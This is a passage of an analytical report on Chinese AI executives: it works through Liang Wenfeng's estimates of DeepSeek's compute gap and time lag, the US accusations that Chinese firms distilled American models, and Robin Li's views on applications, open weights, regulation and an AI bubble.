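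Liang's omission of safety is more significant than Tang Jie's in the abridged AGI-Next transcript. Some silence on safety is unsurprising at an investor meeting, which is about returns, but Liang also spoke at length about the company's purpose and its goodwill towards the world, and he laid out a plan for AI that improves itself.

There is some evidence on the other side, such as the anonymous report of DeepSeek's unpublished risk tests. The company was also due to brief the UN Security Council on AI risks alongside American developers in September 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by the Taiwanese financial news site Anue. Liang may leave such matters to colleagues, or he may not consider them relevant to investors.

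### How a shortage of compute becomes a lag in time

Liang's two main numbers, a lag of one to two years and one-twentieth of the compute, are easier to judge together. The calculation below is only a rough check by the author.

Suppose that a model's ability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. A result that needs six units of compute today will then need one unit in a year's time. Suppose also that a follower uses the same methods as the leader but always has one-twentieth of the leader's compute. If the leader's compute stays flat, the follower has to wait for efficiency to improve twentyfold:

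ln 20 / ln 6 ≈ 1.67 years, or about 20 months.

If both companies' compute also triples every year, effective compute grows by 6 × 3 = 18 times a year, and the lag shrinks:

ln 20 / ln 18 ≈ 1.04 years, or about 12 months.

Both answers fall within Liang's range of one to two years, so his numbers are consistent. Because everyone's methods have improved, any lab that waits 20 months can match an old result with a twentieth of the original compute. The one-twentieth figure therefore does not show that DeepSeek is more efficient than American labs are today.

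The same formula gives the share of the leader's compute that a follower needs for a given lag.

| Lag behind the leader | Share needed if compute is flat | Share needed if compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 7% | 1% |
| 12 months | 17% | 6% |
| 6 months | 41% | 24% |
| 3 months | 64% | 49% |

On the second assumption, DeepSeek would need about a quarter of the leader's compute to meet Liang's six-month target and about half to meet his three-month target, or roughly five to ten times its present share. Liang seems to recognise this, because in the transcript he pairs the shorter lag with more than one-twentieth of American compute.

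The model assumes that growth rates stay constant and that the follower learns of each new method immediately, although American labs keep many of their methods secret. It also assumes that the follower gets no help from the leader's models. It leaves out differences in data and staff, and the compute that companies spend on serving customers.

### What outside measurements suggest

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a shorter average lag than Liang's estimate. In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (January 2026), it combined many benchmarks into one scale and measured how long Chinese models took to match each level reached by American models. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. Under the model above, a company would need 19 to 35 percent of the leader's compute to stay seven months behind, far more than Liang says DeepSeek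 has.

More recent results vary greatly by skill. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 took only about two months to match Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities, but it was still far behind at exploiting them.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are comparing different models. Epoch AI can measure only models that outsiders can test. In the transcript, Liang expects DeepSeek to come close to American models of similar size but sees a large gap with a bigger one that its developer had not made public. Matching it would take a model with perhaps 150 billion active parameters, which he hoped to begin training at the end of 2026 at the earliest. Both estimates could be right if the lag is seven months on public models and a year or more on the best private ones.

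### The dispute over training on American models' outputs

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also help explain the short measured lag. The stronger model's answers can replace some of the human-labelled data that Liang says DeepSeek cannot afford at American scale. Distillation doesn't come up in the transcript.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one cause among several.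 In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

The practice is common, as the officials say, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, so calling it standard doesn't answer the complaint that Chinese companies broke those terms.

Distillation probably doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's progress. A model's answers reveal little about its internal design, so DeepSeek could not have copied V2's memory-saving attention mechanism from them. Compute and shared methods alone are enough to explain Liang's one-to-two-year lag, as the calculation above shows. The seven-month average lag is harder to explain that way, which makes the US official's view more plausible, although some Chinese labs have more chips than DeepSeek and that could also partly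 explain the shorter lag.

If DeepSeek's progress depends mostly on distilling American models, its lag should grow as American companies get better at blocking distillation. If Liang is right that the lag is mainly due to limited compute, it should shrink as DeepSeek spends its 150 billion yuan on chips.

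## Robin Li of Baidu on catching up and on regulation

Robin Li speaks in public much more often than Liang Wenfeng and has set his company a different goal. Since 2023 he has argued that Chinese companies should put less effort into foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other software, and more into finding uses for them. His views on open weights and on the American lead have changed during that time.

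### Fewer models, more applications

In November 2023 Li said at an industry event in Shenzhen that constantly redeveloping foundation models was "an enormous waste of social resources". He compared a large model to an operating system, saying that developers need only a few of them and can build millions of applications on top (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). Some of the big winners of the smartphone era, such as Uber and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), were apps, and Li thought the best AI applications had yet to appear in either China or the United States.

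Li had a point about duplication. China had more than 200 large models by then, and Li said that many had few users, as Sun (2024) recalled in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S.* But Baidu had launched Ernie 4.0 a month earlier, and Li suggested that people used Ernie far more than its Chinese rivals. If developers settled on a few models, Ernie would probably be among them, so he was in effect advising competitors to leave a market in which Baidu had a head start.

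In March 2024 Li told the state broadcaster CCTV that Ernie 4 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 at Chinese-language tasks. His example was *qinyuanchun*, a classical verse form of 114 characters with a strict metre. *Baidu CEO says its AI model bests OpenAI's GPT-4* (Che, 2024) noted that Baidu had repeatedly claimed to match or beat OpenAI and that users had criticised it for this. Chinese verse is a narrow test that favours a Chinese company, so even a clear win would be weak evidence about the overall gap.

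Two months later, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he said that AGI was more than ten years away. NBC Bay Area quoted him as saying that the best models were far from human intelligence and that nobody knew how to get there. He also worried about the pace of improvement, which he called "too slow".

### The turn to open weights

Li spent much of 2024 defending closed models. In April he argued that open models look cheaper at first but are less efficient, because a commercial provider can share its computing costs among many customers. A company that runs its own copy has to buy enough chips for its busiest hour and leave some idle the rest of the time. In a closed-door talk that September, he said that open models were too inefficient for future development and that the gap between Chinese models and OpenAI's would probably widen. Sun only paraphrases that prediction, so Li's exact claim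 is uncertain.

The argument about shared costs concerns who runs a model, not whether the model is open. A cloud company can host an open model for thousands of customers and spread the cost just as well. Baidu was selling access to a closed model at the time, which gave it a reason to treat the two questions as one.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made Li's position hard to defend, because one of the world's best models was now free to download. "Innovation can't be planned", Li said in Dubai the following month. He acknowledged that the cost of running AI was falling fast, but said "you just cannot stop investing" and that companies had to invest to be at "the very front" of the technology. Lim (2025) observed in *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* that Baidu's early lead in China was by then under threat.

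By November 2025 Baidu was releasing open weights too. Li said it did so because an open model gets more attention and more people are willing to try it. He still didn't think openness was the key to creating value. He also pointed out that open weights are not fully open source, since outsiders cannot see the training data and so cannot reproduce the model. Liang makes a much more ambitious case for openness, arguing that it helps with recruitment and can help keep a few companies from monopolising AI.

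### The TIME interview

Li made those remarks about openness in an interview with TIME magazine, the fullest English account of his views. Campbell (2026) interviewed him at Baidu's annual conference in November 2025 and published an edited version in January as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*.

Li thought China was "probably two, three generations behind" the United States in AI chips but "not that far behind" on models. He gave no figure for models, though the average lag of seven months reported by Epoch AI fits his description. Liang blames the gap in models on the gap in chips. Li was less worried about chips because he expected most of the value to come from applications, and he thought China had many uses for AI that Americans "don't even know" they need. He would still very much like Nvidia's most advanced chips.

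He also conceded that Baidu probably could not match what Google and OpenAI spend on training. He said Chinese companies compete on cost instead because they have weaker chips, poorer customers and more rivals. He claimed some Chinese models cost a tenth or even a hundredth as much to run as their American counterparts, but he named no models, so readers cannot check the comparison.

Baidu trains its models with particular products in mind. It wanted Ernie 5.0, which it had just unveiled, to be good at search and at writing scripts for digital humans, the computer-generated presenters that sell goods in live video. Li said he did not think about AGI a lot and was "not even convinced" that one model could be better than anyone at everything. He argued that even someone as smart as Einstein can't solve a problem without knowing it exists.

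This is a good argument for working closely with factories and shops, but a weak one against AGI. A general model can learn about a factory's problem as a new engineer does, by being told or by looking at the records. Li was also using a stricter definition of AGI than he had in Paris, where he defined it as AI as smart as a human. A system could count as AGI without being the best at everything, and such a system would be enough for Liang's purposes.

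Li's doubts about AGI came up when Campbell asked him about American policymakers who talk of a "Manhattan Project" to build it. Li accepted the comparison, saying that mainstream Americans see AGI as a huge investment to put their country ahead of China and everyone else, while "we care more about applications". In the printed version he says that the state is making this investment, but in TIME's transcript of the video he says only "they", which is more accurate because companies such as Google and OpenAI pay for most American frontier training. He thought the spending helped humanity explore what was possible, and said Baidu was following it very closely.

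### Regulation half a step behind

When asked whether the United States was being reckless and should regulate AI as China does, Li said he would be "very careful about that". He wants guardrails, but he thinks governments should stay half a step behind the technology and write rules after watching how it develops. He argued that regulators can't be expected to understand a model better than its developers do, and that rules written ahead of the technology become a "speed bump for innovation".

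Li himself brought up the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, which asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He recalled that American opinion leaders had wanted the delay to make sure that AI was safe, "but nothing really happened in China". He seems to have meant that China had less public argument but more regulation, because he went on to say that Chinese rules do guide new technologies.

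The letter did not produce a pause in the United States either. Baidu had launched its first Ernie chatbot that same month and had little reason to want one. China's internet regulator issued some of the world's first rules on generative AI in July 2023, as Confino noted, but these covered services offered to the public and did not limit how powerful a model could be or how quickly companies could build new ones.

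Some Chinese regulation is stricter than Li's principle would allow. He told Campbell that driverless taxis cannot operate in China until a regulation permits them, whereas in the United States they can operate unless a regulation forbids them. Baidu's driverless taxis run in about 22 cities, and Li wants to put them wherever regulators will let him, so he has a direct financial interest in rules that come later and are less strict.

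Waiting half a step can work when early harms are small and easy to see, like a robotaxi blocking a junction. It works poorly for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence of the danger might be an attack. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments, which Baidu has not, agreed to set risk thresholds before they need them. Li is right that developers usually know more than regulators, but that is also a reason to make developers share their test results.

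### Li's speeches in November 2026

A year after the interview, Li was more worried about whether AI would pay. At Baidu's annual conference on 12 November 2026, he compared AI to electricity. He said companies had seen disappointing returns because they had swapped in a new motor without redesigning the factory, according to Xinhua's *Robin Li Proposes Three Principles of Organisational Evolution* (2026). He proposed the "intelligent organisation", which assigns work by task, records what employees know so that AI agents can use it, and measures the results. Baidu offered itself as an example, and TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026) gave the company's figures, which measure activity rather than profit: agents active daily inside Baidu rose from about 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, and the tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000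 to more than a million.

Five days later, he told business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen that most companies had yet to see significant gains in revenue or profit from AI. He warned that if this did not change, fears of a bubble "could well become a reality" (AsiaOne, *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble*, 2026). He had made a similar prediction in 2024, when he compared the boom to the dot-com bubble and expected about one percent of companies to stand out (Tech.co, *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst*).

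Robin Li came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in a Baidu video in which one of the company's digital humans interviews him. A Baidu source told Yicai that Li's own appearance in the video is partly real footage and partly computer-generated. Li says that AI could not be a chief executive because it has no mission of its own, and that people must set the direction. His greatest fear for the next ten years is that AI will replace huge numbers of workers while no new demand appears to employ them. Li Xinma (2026), in *Baidu's AI: Late to Market or Playing the Long Game?*, paraphrases Robin Li as calling this a bigger risk than AI getting out of control, but Yicai's account of the video does not include the comparison.

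### Does a focus on applications mean that China is not racing?

Li's contrast between an American focus on AGI and a Chinese focus on applications is common in China. Gong Ke, a professor at Nankai University, made a version of it on a panel at Davos in January 2026, when he pointed out that the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 never mentions AGI. Its targets are adoption rates for AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* has the transcript.

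The plan is decent evidence of what the government wants most from AI in the next few years, but much weaker evidence that China is not competing at the frontier. Gong added that the plan doesn't mention chips either, and that the government understands the importance of both. China is plainly trying to catch up in chips, so the omission doesn't prove a lack of interest. On the same panel, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, measured her company against the frontier labs, saying it had built comparable models with one percent of the resources.

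Baidu is also still competing. In his conference speech on 12 November, Li described two directions for the industry, raising the limits of intelligence and putting models to use, and said that Baidu was pursuing both. National Business Daily reported that Baidu would keep investing in a next generation of "more frontier" foundation models. *Robin Li: The Pitfalls Baidu Has Hit in the Age of AI* (Liu, 2026) reports that Baidu has stopped its business units from training their own models and given the job to one department. This consolidation is consistent with Li's earlier complaint about waste.

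Baidu's new 1,024-chip computing system, due on the market in 2027, can train models with five trillion parameters, Li Xinma wrote. A digital shop assistant needs far fewer, but Baidu also rents out computing power, so its customers may do much of that training. The model Baidu released at the conference, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, uses only 14 billion parameters at a time, a small fraction of Liang's guess for the largest American models. A "Flash" model is normally a smaller, faster version, so its size does not show how large Baidu's biggest model is.

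Li's commercial position is a reason to discount what he says about priorities. Baidu has fallen behind on models, so it benefits if investors judge it by its applications, although it isn't leading there either. In September 2026 ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users, who opened it 72 times a month on average, while Ernie's users opened it fewer than 20 times. Baidu's revenue had fallen for six quarters in a row, according to ifeng's *Robin Li Warns of an AI Bubble at the APEC Summit* (2026), and renting out chips supplied a growing share of its profit. EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026) reported that its revenue from AI cloud infrastructure grew by 94 percent in the third quarter. More applications would bring more customers for that computing power, so Li would gain from wider adoption even if other companies made the successful products.

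Li also says "we" as if he speaks for China, but he can't be describing the whole industry, because Liang is pursuing AGI. Applications and frontier research are less separate than Li suggests. He himself said in Paris that an application-driven approach can spur innovation in foundation models (China Daily, 2024). An agent that handles a week of office work needs to plan, write code and correct its mistakes, and companies competing to sell such agents will keep improving those skills whether or not they call the goal AGI.

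The narrower claim that Baidu itself is not trying to reach AGI first is easier to defend. But even that may be partly due to a lack of resources, since Li says Baidu can't match American training budgets and doesn't have the chips he would like to buy.
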